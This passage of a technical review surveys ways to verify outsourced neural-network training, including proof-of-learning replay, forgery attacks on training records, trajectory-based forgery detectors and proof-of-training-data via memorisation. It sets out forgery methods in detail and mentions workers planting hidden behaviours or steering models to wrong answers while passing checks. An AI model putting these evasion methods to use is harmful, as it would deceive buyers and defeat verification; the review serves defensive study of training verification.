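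This matters little to a buyer who supplied the data, but more under a contract that lets the worker choose the data and keep them secret. Jia and colleagues suggest that the two sides could use cryptography to compute on the data without revealing them, though this would take more computation.

### Can someone forge a record?

Jia and colleagues divide forgeries into four classes, according to what the forger tries to produce:

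- **Retraining-based:** an exact copy of the honest trainer's record.
- **Stochastic:** a different record that ends at the same weights and in which every step is valid.
- **Structurally correct:** a record that has all the right parts and passes the check, although at least one step is false.
- **Distillation-based:** a valid record for a modified model that performs as well as the original.

The noise in training makes an exact copy of the record practically impossible, since the forger would have to hit the same path out of an enormous number. A forger who has the finished weights might instead try to find a new path by working backwards. This means solving the following equation for the earlier weights, W(t−1):

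W(t−1) − W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t−1)) = 0

The forger repeats this until the weights look random. No known formula solves the equation for a deep network, so the forger has to guess a solution and improve it. Each guess requires a gradient, which takes up most of the computation in a training step, so going backwards should take at least as much computation as going forwards. In tests on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, it took at least ten times as much. Jia and colleagues could not prove the general claim, so they state it as a conjecture.

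The backward paths were also poor forgeries. When the researchers took 50 steps backwards from their trained ResNet models, the reproduction errors were 0.048 and 0.016 of the reference distance, against 0.001 and 0.002 for honest steps. Both backward errors exceed a threshold of 0.01, the second only narrowly. In a separate test, the researchers trained models for 50 steps and then tried to go back 50 steps to the start, but the weights they reached failed the randomness test.

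It is much cheaper to join two honest pieces of training. Suppose a worker has copied a finished model, A:

1. The worker fine-tunes A for one epoch and gets a slightly different model, B. These steps are real, but the record begins with A, which fails the randomness test.
2. The worker trains a new network of the same architecture from random weights for a short time and gets a poor model, C. These steps are also real, and the start passes the test.
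3. The worker puts the two pieces together, so that the record runs from random weights to C, then to A, and finally to B.

Every step will replay correctly except the one from C to A. C and A are unrelated, so the distance between them is close to the reference distance, which is about 71 for ResNet-20. This is far larger than any real update, so a verifier who replays the largest update in each epoch will find this step immediately. A verifier who checks 200 of the 78,000 steps at random has only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check 74,100 steps.

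These odds apply to a full-length record with only one false step. To produce such a record, the worker would have to run nearly all of the steps the buyer ordered, or reuse a genuine record from an earlier job. A worker who wants to save on training must either submit a shorter record or fake more steps. If the contract fixes the number of steps, the buyer can spot a short record by counting them.

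Random checks work better when more of the record is false. If a share s of the stretches is false and the verifier checks m stretches at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is about 1 − (1 − s)^m. When a tenth of the record is false, that chance is 65% with ten checks and 95% with 29. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten checks on small networks. They found that 31% to 49% of forged records passed when a tenth of the run was fake, 2% to 4% when three tenths were, and none when half was. The forgers in these tests did not try to make their false stretches pass a replay.

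Checking the largest updates is good for finding a jump, but it can miss work the worker left out. In Xia and colleagues' system, the verifier ranks steps by how unusual the reported loss and update size are, then checks more of the unusual ones. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the unusual group included nine of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only one of 15 skipped updates. Focusing on unusual steps cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong learning rates. In a test with skipped updates, the verifier needed so many extra checks that the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks.

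Jia and colleagues point out that a worker who knows how many updates the verifier checks could also hide a jump by raising the learning rate to make a few genuine updates in each epoch larger than the jump. They suggest checking more updates, adding some random checks, and testing the model's accuracy during training, because very large updates would probably reduce it. A verifier should therefore check both the largest updates and some random ones, and choose the random ones only after the worker has committed to the whole record.

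The term "distillation-based" covers a student trained on a teacher's outputs and also any altered copy that works as well as the original, such as a fine-tuned or pruned one. The randomness test detects these copies if the record begins with the original model, and checking the largest updates detects them if the worker added a false beginning to the record.

Replay alone does not expose a student model that was really trained from random weights if the worker keeps a truthful record. Its start passes the randomness test and its steps replay correctly, because they are real training steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a record "cannot be used to connect the model to its surrogate", meaning a model that someone trained to imitate it. Fang and colleagues also leave this class out of their analysis. The buyer can still compare the data and loss in the record with those in the order.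 A truthful record of distillation includes the teacher's outputs in the training data, so a worker who wants to hide them has to falsify the record.

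## Why can a false training record pass replay?

In 2021 Jia and colleagues supported their claim about how much computation it takes to forge a training record only with their own failed attempts and an unproved conjecture. Five months later Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published a counterexample, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They made up the intermediate checkpoints and altered the training examples until the false record passed replay.

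Most of the records that Zhang and colleagues forged replayed with smaller errors than honest ones and took less time to produce. On CIFAR-10, a forged record needed only 1,000 to 6,000 steps, while honest training took 78,000. A buyer who ordered 78,000 steps would notice the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier can't stop the forgery by demanding a minimum number of steps, which is true of their test on ten classes of ImageNet, a larger photo collection. There the forged record could run to 18,000 steps, and the honest one had 20,200. They acknowledge that the forgery works only if the verifier doesn't know the dataset beforehand, so it would fail against a buyer who supplied the data.

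The original team replied in 2022, with Fang as first author, and found that the counterexample depended on loose settings. Zhang and colleagues had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and on CIFAR-100 they allowed an error of 10% of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues made both settings ten times stricter, the forgery stopped working on CIFAR-100. They also argued that the verifier, not the forger, should choose these settings. However, the 2021 paper had presented one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, as adequate, so Zhang and colleagues' interval of 100 was stricter than the original advice. Fang and colleagues also plot the same forgery passing on both CIFAR datasets at a threshold of 0.008, so its success may depend less on the settings than their text suggests.

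They still agreed that replay could be fooled, and they built forgeries that were far cheaper and did not need loose settings. They traced the weakness to three assumptions that a verifier makes:

- Reproducibility: an honest step replays to within a small error, and the verifier can set a threshold that separates this error from false work.
- Representativeness: a small set of steps can stand for the whole record.
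- Cheapness: nobody can take finished weights and build a valid record that ends in them for less than the cost of training.

### When is the error threshold too loose?

Write g for the update in the record and g′ for the update the verifier gets by replaying the same stretch. Both start from the same weights, so the reproduction error is the length of g − g′, which can never exceed the two lengths added together:

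‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, the recorded update has length 0.2 and the replayed one has length 0.3. The error is at most 0.5, so the stretch passes even if the two updates point in opposite directions. Fang and colleagues forged a record entirely from steps this small, without any training. It passed on both of their image classifiers even though the verifier replayed every step. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it could make honest records fail too.

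As a way to set the threshold with less computation, Jia and colleagues suggested using the average size of a few ordinary updates. Under this threshold, if the verifier replays single steps, a worker can skip any update smaller than that average, record no change, and pass.

Ideally, the verifier would use the lowest threshold that honest work can meet. Fang and colleagues proved that one exists. They treat the honest update from a given checkpoint as random because of hardware noise. Let P(r) be the probability that an honest update lands within distance r of the average honest update. If the noise is spread smoothly, so that no single point or sphere has a positive probability, P(r) starts at 0 and rises toward 1 without jumps. It therefore reaches any value in between, such as 99.9%, at some smallest r, which is the tightest threshold that accepts 99.9% of honest steps.

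The proof gives no way to calculate the radius. The verifier would need to know P(r), which depends on the worker's hardware, the software libraries and the weights at that step, and nobody has a good enough model of how these produce noise. Jia and colleagues assumed that the noise follows the same distribution throughout training. Zhang and colleagues observed larger errors early in training than late, so a threshold loose enough for the early steps is too loose for the later ones.

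Fang and colleagues proved a matching result for forgeries. For a given distribution of false updates, there is a largest threshold that accepts no more than a chosen share of them. If this is lower than the tightest threshold for honest work, no threshold can both accept the honest work and keep forgeries within that share.

Their practical repair is to scale the threshold to the size of the update:

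‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, the threshold in the example above falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The rule also limits the angle between the two updates. If the error is shorter than both updates, it is the shortest side of the triangle the three form, so the angle is less than 60 degrees. With α = 0.1, the angle is less than 6 degrees. Two unrelated updates in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they fail.

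With α = 1, the scaled threshold rejected both the new forgery and the one by Zhang and colleagues. It didn't reject honest training for being slow, since a model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs. But the rule allows an angle of up to 60 degrees, which is generous, and Fang and colleagues don't claim that it is optimal. They also leave open whether a forger could get past an optimal rule.

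Nguyen and colleagues use a similar rule, which divides the error by the distance the replay moved. At their loosest threshold, 0.84, a recorded update could pass while pointing as much as 57 degrees away from the replayed one.

### Checking gradients instead of distances

A single distance can hide a large change to a few weights, so Su and colleagues replaced it with a more detailed comparison. Their verifier replays a stretch of training, then uses the same batch to compute the gradient of the loss at the replayed end point and at the recorded one. It compares the two gradients number by number, and the sizes of the differences must stay within limits at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. Su and colleagues measured the limits on honest replays across ten types of graphics processor, then tripled them as a safety margin. Fewer than 0.5% of honest steps exceeded even the original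 limits.

The method was tested against a worker who trains on the ordered data but also pushes the model towards wrong answers on 100 chosen examples, as hard as the check allows. The table shows how many of these answers the worker changed when the verifier used a fixed threshold on the distance between weights.

| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large (text) | Qwen3-4B (text) | ResNet-152 (images) |
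|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer stretches need a looser threshold, which gives the worker more room to cheat. With the gradient check, the worker changed none of the model's answers at any interval. This is a strong result because Su and colleagues chose examples on which the model was already nearly undecided. The check also caught every worker who merely skimped on each step, for instance by dropping a tenth of each batch.

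Su and colleagues did not compare their method with the scaled threshold, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from using gradients. Their limits may stop working if the model or hardware changes a lot, and the check only finds cheating that shows up in the gradients. It also relies on a contract that fixes the starting weights, learning rate, seed and data order. The earlier forgers could choose at least some of these to suit their records.

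A verifier can avoid the threshold problem by removing the noise. If replay matches the record bit for bit, as Xia and colleagues achieved for fine-tuning, the threshold can be zero. An exact match takes a lot of computation and storage when the worker and verifier have different hardware. One method logs how the worker's machine rounded its calculations. Su and colleagues estimate that it adds 4.75 times as much computation as their own method and needs about 1,149 times the storage.

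### Which steps should the verifier check?

A verifier who replays only part of a record needs that part to represent the rest. Fang and colleagues call a set of steps representative if it contains at least one false step whenever the full record does, so checking the set is as good as checking everything. The full record qualifies, but checking it saves no work, and nobody knows how to find a smaller representative set. Finding one would require a better understanding of how updates depend on one another during training, which optimisation researchers are still trying to work out.

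The verifier chooses which updates to check by size alone, so the checked updates are not representative of the whole record. Fang and colleagues built a working forgery from a trick that Jia and colleagues had warned about. They included a few large genuine updates in each epoch, which drew the checks away from the invented rest of the record. A verifier who checked the five largest updates in each epoch found nothing wrong, although checking a sixth would have exposed the fraud. Their formula implies that the forgery takes about a third as much computation as honest training if the worker saves every step.

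This forger has to know how many updates the verifier will check. Fang and colleagues assume the forger knows this, although they criticise Zhang and colleagues for assuming that their forger knows the threshold. Fang and colleagues' assumption is sensible for hired work, because a worker who does several jobs for the same buyer can learn the verifier's rule from past audits.

Random checks remove this influence if the worker can't predict them. Nguyen et al. and Su et al. therefore both pick the stretches using a public random number that doesn't exist until the worker has committed to the record, such as one derived from the next block of a blockchain.

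Random checks can also miss tampering that is confined to a single stretch of the run. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that their ten checks would catch it only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run. That may be good enough for a buyer who worries about paying for work that nobody did, because skipping one stretch saves the worker almost nothing. But it is poor protection against a worker who uses one stretch to plant a hidden behaviour.

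A deposit can partly make up for sparse checks, because a smaller chance of being caught can deter a worker who stands to lose more money. For a fine-tuning job of a million steps, Su and colleagues calculated that the worker must deposit about $256 if the verifier audits 10% of the run, $493 if it audits 5%, and $2,436 if it audits 1%. This assumes that the worker cares about money and that the buyer can estimate what the worker would gain by cheating, which is difficult when the gain is a hidden behaviour rather than a saving on computation.

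A verifier can't make up for a bad threshold by changing how they choose which steps to replay. If every step in a record is false but small enough to pass, they will accept the record no matter which steps they replay or how many.

### Could a worker build a valid record backwards?

Suppose the verifier has a perfect threshold and replays every step. A worker who copied a finished model would then need a path of genuine training steps from random weights to exactly those finished weights. Cheapness is the assumption that this costs at least as much as honest training:

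E[cost of F(D, W_T)] ≥ E[cost of honest training]

E stands for the average, D for the training data and W_T for the finished weights. F is any method that takes D and W_T and returns a valid record ending in W_T.

The conjecture by Jia and colleagues covers only methods that work backwards one step at a time. A forger might reduce the computation these methods need by taking fewer, larger steps. When Jia and colleagues tried this on a small network, the errors grew quickly at learning rates above 0.0001. This result is evidence against one shortcut, but the assumption has to hold for every possible method.

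Proving that forging a training record is hard would require a better theory of how deep networks learn. Some simple models have a loss with a single lowest point. Every complete training run ends there, so anyone can reach the finished weights by training normally. The loss of a deep network has many low points, with many routes to each. Independent runs end far apart, so a forger who trains normally is very unlikely to reach the copied weights. But the forger, unlike an honest worker, knows in advance where the route must end. Nobody has shown whether this knowledge reduces the computation needed to find a valid route. Distillation doesn't answer the question, because it passes on a model's behaviour without reproducing its exact weights.

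Fang and colleagues could prove only what a cheap method would have to be like. For instance, it couldn't rely on luck. If C is the cost of an honest run and E its average, the probability that an honest run costs no more than a fraction c of the average is at most

Var(C) / ((1 − c)² · E²)

Suppose the standard deviation of the compute used in honest runs is 10% of the average. Then at most 4% of honest runs use half the average or less, and a worker who kept retraining would need at least 27 attempts for a two-in-three chance of getting one. A low-compute method of forging records would therefore have to produce kinds of records that honest training seldom does. A verifier might one day test for such records, but the result doesn't rule out such a method.

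Fang and colleagues also tried to steer training towards a known set of weights, and failed each time. They looked for training pictures that would move their model closer to the target, but found none, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training on the target model's own answers. Made-up training data didn't work either, because reducing the loss tended to increase the distance to the target. A specially designed update rule brought the model closer, but the model was still far from the target after as much computation as a genuine training run. Fang and colleagues believe that no method currently exists that does this with little computation. Their evidence comes from two small image classifiers and a few strategies, so it is much weaker than a proof.

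Even a proof of how much compute a false record takes would help a buyer less than it would help the owner of a stolen model. A thief claiming a particular model has to reach its exact weights, but a hired worker can deliver any weights that pass the buyer's acceptance test. The worker can therefore look for a valid, low-compute training path to any model that passes.

Three years after the original proposal, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness of replay-based schemes "has not been fixed yet". The 2026 repairs by Su and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues improve the threshold and the choice of steps, but neither group proves that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training. Chang and colleagues instead set limits on what a forger can do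 and find two kinds of forgery that remain possible, manipulating the training algorithm and fabricating the data. They prove that an honest trajectory shares more information with its training data than one forged by manipulating the algorithm. When the data are fabricated, their distribution differs from that of the real data. In both cases, they argue, it should be hard to reconstruct realistic training data from the forged trajectory, so a verifier can look for signs of forgery without having the original data.

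## Can the path of the weights betray invented training without a replay?

A worker who copied a finished model, or stopped training early, has to invent the missing checkpoints. Invented weights may change from one checkpoint to the next in ways that trained weights don't. Several groups have therefore looked for signs of faked training in the sequence of checkpoints instead of rerunning the recorded steps. Their tests suit contracts that let the worker keep the data or settings secret, because replay needs both.

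### Comparing the updates with those of honest runs

Zhang and colleagues built VERITRAIN to catch lazy cloud providers. (This is not the Zhang group that forged records to fool replay.) The system examines how much each weight changed from one epoch to the next. The provider trains the model and passes the weights from every epoch to a checking program on the same machine. The program runs inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The user receives the final weights and a signed verdict, but not the earlier checkpoints, which might reveal the provider's secret settings.

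The verifier first needs examples of honest training, from a model with the same architecture that ran for the same number of epochs on similar data. It then looks for three kinds of cheating:

- **Direct copy.** The worker takes the trajectory of a model trained for another task, and cuts or repeats the list of weights until it has the right length.
- **Random noise.** The worker trains for 10 of the 100 epochs and makes up the rest with random numbers, as described earlier.
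- **Curve fitting.** The worker trains for 10 epochs, fits a smooth curve to the values of each weight, and reads the other 90 values off the curve. The curve is an exponential, y = a·exp(−bx) + c, or a straight line if no exponential fits.

To detect the copies and the noise, the verifier uses an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Here the input, x, is the list of all weight changes in one epoch, which the network reduces to 16 numbers and expands into a reconstruction, x′. Because it trains only on updates from honest training, it should rebuild those well and others badly. The verifier rejects a record if the reconstruction error, ‖x − x′‖², is too large. Updates shrink as training goes on, so Zhang and colleagues split each run into four groups of epochs (for example 1–5, 6–10, 11–45 and 46–99) and train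 a separate autoencoder for each.

Fitted curves follow real training closely enough to pass the autoencoder, but they are too smooth because they lack the jitter that random batches cause in real weights. The verifier takes the 99 successive changes of each weight and applies the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, a standard time-series test. A small p-value is evidence that the series is stationary, meaning it keeps returning to a fixed level instead of wandering. In honest runs the p-values are spread between 0 and 1, while in fitted records most are close to 0. This is because each change on an exponential curve equals the previous one multiplied by e^(−b), so the series shrinks steadily and never wanders.

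Zhang and colleagues describe a stationary series as one that lacks randomness. That isn't quite right, since pure noise around a fixed level is stationary too. But their verdict doesn't depend on this description, because the verifier compares the whole distribution of p-values, u, with the distribution from honest runs, v:

JSD(u, v) = √( ½·KL(u, r) + ½·KL(v, r) )

Here r is the average of the distributions u and v, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if u and v are identical.

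The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and UTKFace, a collection of face photographs that the models classified by gender. They trained each model ten times for 100 epochs. The models were small, and one had only 8,193 trainable weights because the rest of the network was frozen.

In the test of direct copying, the worker passed off a CIFAR-10 record as training on faces. The record's reconstruction errors in the first two groups of epochs were at least ten times those of honest runs. Records filled with random noise also had larger errors than honest ones wherever the epochs were invented. For fitted records, the Jensen–Shannon distance was at least three times the honest value on all four combinations of model and dataset, and about ten times on one. On one small network, the stationarity test still worked when the verifier checked only 5% of the weights.

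The verifier's data don't have to match the user's exactly. In another experiment, the models guessed the type of a place, such as a restaurant, from the times people checked in there on Instagram. The verifier had data from Los Angeles and the user had data from London. The honest London record had an average distance of 0.105, compared with about 0.10 for honest Los Angeles records and 0.256 for fitted ones.

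However, a cut-off that works for one task may fail on another. For one of the face models, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.40 separated honest from fitted records perfectly. On the Instagram data, a cut-off of 0.10 would reject a typical honest record, and one of 0.40 would accept a typical forgery. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that each pair of dataset and model needs its own detector. They trained theirs on ten honest runs, which takes ten times as much computation as the job being checked. A verifier can reuse a detector for many customers who order the same popular model, but a buyer with an unusual order can't share the computation with others.

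VERITRAIN also accepts the record of an earlier run of the same task when a worker submits it as new work. Zhang and colleagues don't count this as an attack, because all the weights come from real training. A buyer who paid for a new run probably would count it as one.

### When the forger imitates real statistics

Zhang and colleagues also tested a forger who knows the autoencoder's weights. By adding carefully chosen noise to invented updates, the forger got lower reconstruction errors than honest runs did. The stationarity test still detected the forged records, but the forger hadn't tried to pass it, because the researchers knew of no way to do so. They also didn't test the simpler trick of adding realistic jitter to the fitted curves.

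More recent experiments suggest that imitation can work very well. Besides the random replays described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues give the verifier a statistical detector trained on one reference run. For every batch, the worker reports 15 or 16 summary numbers, such as the loss, the length of the gradient and the share of its entries that are positive. The detector looks for steps that don't fit their neighbours. To fool it, a forger trains for part of the run, then repeats the numbers from the last real epoch with a little noise added.

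None of the three detectors tested could recognise these forgeries. Given one forged and one honest record, a detector rated the forged one more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A separate check for repeated epochs also failed because the noise hid the repetition, and only replay caught the forgeries. The main detector had picked out runs with corrupted training labels 98% and 100% of the time on two of the three networks, so it wasn't simply a poor detector.

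Nguyen and colleagues' forger had an easier task than VERITRAIN's, since inventing a few summary numbers is simpler than inventing a full set of weights. Nguyen and colleagues suggest recomputing the summaries during replay and comparing them with the reported ones. This would remove the forger's advantage only in the stretches that the verifier replays.

Summary numbers are more useful against tampering that affects every step. One of them, the effective signal, measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in direction:

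η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

where ḡ is the mean of the entries and σ their standard deviation. If a worker flips the sign of a share s of the entries, η falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value. Flipping 30% leaves only 16% of the signal, and the check caught every such run. With 10% flipped, it caught none on two of the networks and 29% on the third. This kind of sabotage doesn't save the worker any computation, so the check offers little protection against someone who bills for work they skipped.

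A detector built on a single reference run can also reject too many honest workers. Nguyen and colleagues tuned theirs to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. With new reference runs, it rejected an average of 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% of honest runs on the three networks, mostly because one reference run for each network was unusual.

### Properties that an honest chain should have

In *Provenance of Training without Training Data* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues proposed six general properties that an honest chain of checkpoints should have. They argued that a verifier could check these properties without the original data, and that a forger would struggle to satisfy all six at once without training.

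Xie, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *A2-DIDM*, use three checks of this kind, one of which they took from Liu and colleagues' method:

- **The start should be unusually close to the end.** Training moves the weights only part of the way from where they began, so the finished model still resembles its own starting weights. The verifier draws a set of other random starts and measures their distances to the finished model. The recorded start must be closer than their average by at least five standard deviations, which would happen by luck less than once in a million draws.
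- **The start should look random.** The weights in each layer must follow the expected distribution and be independent of one another.
- **Neighbouring checkpoints should be similar.** The change between them must stay below a set limit.

These checks need no reference runs, but they are weaker than they look. The formula for neighbouring checkpoints compares only the overall size of each layer's weights, so two unrelated layers of the same size would pass. The first check is also easy to fake. In a network with 270,000 weights, a rough calculation suggests that a forger could pass it by shifting a random start towards the copied model by about 2% of the start's length. A test of the weights' distribution would be very unlikely to detect the shift. The forger could then fill in the rest of the record with points on a straight line from this start to the copied model. A buyer can rule out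 a shifted start by choosing the random seed, but the worker might then shift the copied model slightly towards the required start.

Xie and colleagues add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the worker show that the checkpoints pass all three checks without revealing the checkpoints. The proof doesn't make the checks stricter.

Chang and colleagues later broke Liu and colleagues' scheme. Their forger trains the finished model on wrongly labelled data while pulling it towards a random start, then reverses the order of the checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, the forged and honest records gave the same values for five of the six properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should be smaller in honest training. It was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forged one, so the verifier would have preferred the forgery.

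The attack relied on conditions that Liu and colleagues had ruled out. They assumed that the forger had no more than about a tenth of the training data and didn't know the starting weights, and that the record included every epoch. Chang and colleagues gave the forger all of the data and the original random seed, and saved a checkpoint only every five epochs. A hired worker usually has all of the data, so Liu and colleagues' assumption about data usually fails for outsourced training. But a worker who downloads someone else's model rarely knows its starting weights, which makes this forgery harder.

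### Two ways to forge a path

Chang and colleagues asked what forged records have in common instead of adding more properties to the list. They consider a dispute in which several people claim to have trained the same model. The verifier receives each claimant's checkpoints and training program, but not the training data. The verifier can run the program but can't easily see how it works.

They limit the forger with two assumptions. One is that any program that reaches the copied weights with less computation than honest training must use those weights as a target. The other is that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than running the training program once, unless the program produces the same update for any data. These assumptions leave the two kinds of forgery mentioned earlier:

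- **Algorithm manipulation.** The data are real, but the training program secretly steers towards the copied model.
- **Data fabrication.** The training program is honest, but the path doesn't come from any realistic data.

A simple way to manipulate the algorithm is to add a term to the loss:

L′ = L(D_i) + α · d(M_i, M)

L(D_i) is the ordinary loss on the data, M_i is the current model, M is the copied model, and d is the distance between the two models. A larger α makes training reach M faster. Because every step is a real run of the submitted program, the record replays correctly. Fang and colleagues' forgery, which uses updates small enough to pass as noise, also belongs to this class. Drawing a straight line between a random start and the copied model is data fabrication, and so is the backward training that defeated Liu and colleagues' scheme.

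### What the mutual-information theorem says

In honest training, the data determine where the weights go. In a manipulated run, the target does much of this work, so the path should reveal less about the data. Chang and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x | y)

H(x) is the entropy of x, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(x | y) is the uncertainty that remains once y is known. In symbols, their theorem states that, for algorithm manipulation that takes less computation than honest training,

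I(D; T) > I(D′; T′)

where D and T are the data and a stretch of the trajectory in an honest record, and D′ and T′ are their counterparts in a forged one.

The proof breaks the trajectory into single updates. Each checkpoint depends only on the previous checkpoint, the data and hardware noise. Once the noise cancels out, the mutual information is the sum, over all updates, of how much each update would vary if the data varied. Updates from honest training vary a lot. A program that always steers towards M produces similar updates whatever the data, so its sum is smaller.

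This argument isn't as rigorous as a theorem should be. It treats the entropy of an update plus noise as the sum of their separate entropies, which isn't generally true, and it assumes without proof that steering reduces the variation. If checkpoints are one ordinary gradient step apart, the extra loss term adds the same amount to the update for any data, so steering doesn't change the variation. Over many steps, steering pulls different paths together. The theorem is therefore plausible for checkpoints several epochs apart, but the evidence for the test has to come mainly from experiments.

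### Rebuilding the data from the path

Nobody can measure mutual information directly for objects as large as a neural network's trajectory. Chang and colleagues instead treat training as a communication channel: the data are the message and the trajectory is what the receiver gets. If the two share a lot of information, the verifier should be able to recover something like the original data from the trajectory. The test works as follows:

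1. Check that the record is complete and that its starting weights are valid, as a verifier would before a replay.
2. Create a small set of synthetic pictures. Choose a stretch of the trajectory, load its first checkpoint and train from there on the synthetic pictures with the worker's program.
3. Measure the distance between the result and the last recorded checkpoint of the stretch. Adjust the pictures to reduce it, and repeat with other stretches.
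4. Train several new models from random weights on the finished synthetic pictures, and measure their average accuracy on real test data.

Steps 2 and 3 are called trajectory matching, a method other researchers developed to compress large datasets into small ones. If the trajectory came from real training, the synthetic pictures should contain useful information about the real ones, and models trained on them should do well. The claimant whose record leads to the highest accuracy wins. The verifier doesn't have to replay training on the original data, but still has to do a lot of training.

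Chang and colleagues tested a three-layer network and two deeper ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They adjusted the synthetic pictures 300 times and trained three new models on each set. For each setting, they compared an honest record with seven forged ones. The table shows the accuracy from the honest record divided by the accuracy from the most successful forgery, for different numbers of synthetic pictures. The test picks the right record only if this ratio is above 1.

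| | 10 pictures | 100 pictures | 500 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| CIFAR-100, three-layer network | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

The honest record scored best in every setting with the largest set of synthetic pictures, but a forgery often scored best with smaller sets. (The paper also gives a lower figure, 1.16, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the largest set.) A verifier who doesn't already know which record is honest can't tell from the scores alone whether the set is large enough.

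Steering towards the copied model was the most successful forgery in five of the six settings with the largest set, which makes sense because it also trains on the real data. Straight-line paths were usually much easier to detect, with ratios of up to 10.8. Chang and colleagues conclude that the test works better with larger models and harder datasets. Their CIFAR-100 results support this, but on CIFAR-10 the smallest network had the highest ratio.

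Unlike Chang and colleagues' verifier, a buyer can defend against steering simply by requiring readable source code in the contract, then compiling and running it. To steer towards a copied model, the program needs that model's weights or some other way to access them, which is hard to hide in code that a verifier can inspect.

### One worker and no rival

Chang and colleagues' test chooses the best of several records, but a buyer normally has only one worker and one record. If models trained on the synthetic pictures reach 30% accuracy, whether that is good enough depends on the architecture, the dataset and the number of synthetic pictures. To judge it, the buyer would need an honest run of the same kind for comparison, which takes as much computation as the job itself.

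Even one honest run may not be enough to identify a forgery. At a ratio of 1.07, an honest record scores 32% and a forgery scores 30%. To set a cut-off between them, the buyer would need to know how much the score varies between honest runs, which the published comparison doesn't measure. If honest scores vary by a few percentage points, no cut-off could reliably accept honest workers and reject this forgery. Hiring a second worker would provide another record to compare, but it would double the price, and both workers might cheat.

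The assumptions also fit a stolen model better than a hired job, because a hired worker doesn't have to reach a particular set of weights and may stop early. A shortened run still learns from real data, so realistic synthetic pictures don't show that the worker completed all the steps the buyer paid for.

It is unclear whether any of these tests would work on large language models. VERITRAIN's models had at most about 100,000 trainable weights, and Nguyen and colleagues' had at most about 500,000. Chang and colleagues used larger networks, but only on small images. They note that most trajectory-matching methods are designed for images and could require far more computation for language models, although researchers have begun to develop versions for text and algorithms that need less computation.

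## Can checkpoints show that the ordered data was used?

A worker can run every training step and still lie about the data, and the checkpoints will look real because they come from real training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the task of catching this lie proof-of-training-data. The verifier receives the data and the full training record, and must decide whether the delivered weights came from that data.

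Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgeries that take less compute than honest training. That is enough against a worker who wants to save money, but a worker may also want to hide copyrighted text, a planted behaviour or a teacher model, and may be willing to use extra compute to do so. Proof-of-training-data therefore has to stop any forgery that takes a feasible amount of compute, even if it takes more than honest training.

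Choi and colleagues divide the task into two requirements. The verifier must reject checkpoints that could not have come from the claimed data (faithfulness). The worker must also be unable to find a second dataset that would produce the same checkpoints through honest training (uniqueness).

### What a model remembers of its latest data

A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than fresh text of the same kind. To measure this, the verifier keeps some of the data out of training as a validation set. The memorisation score of a data point d at checkpoint W is

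M(d, W) = (average validation loss at W) − (loss on d at W)

If the average validation loss is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.15, the score is 0.05. An easy text scores high at every checkpoint, whether or not the worker used it, so the verifier also looks at the jump from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_(i−1))

Training on d between the two checkpoints should make the jump positive.

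Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, each stretch of data was memorized best at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a different random data order. They found the same effect in the Pythia models, whose developers published the exact data order. The effect was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. Near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, it had almost vanished in the smaller model but was still clear in the larger one.

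Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more precisely in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced some of the data with new documents. They started with 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose which document from each pair to insert. The control was the institute's own run, which used the same seed and otherwise the same data.

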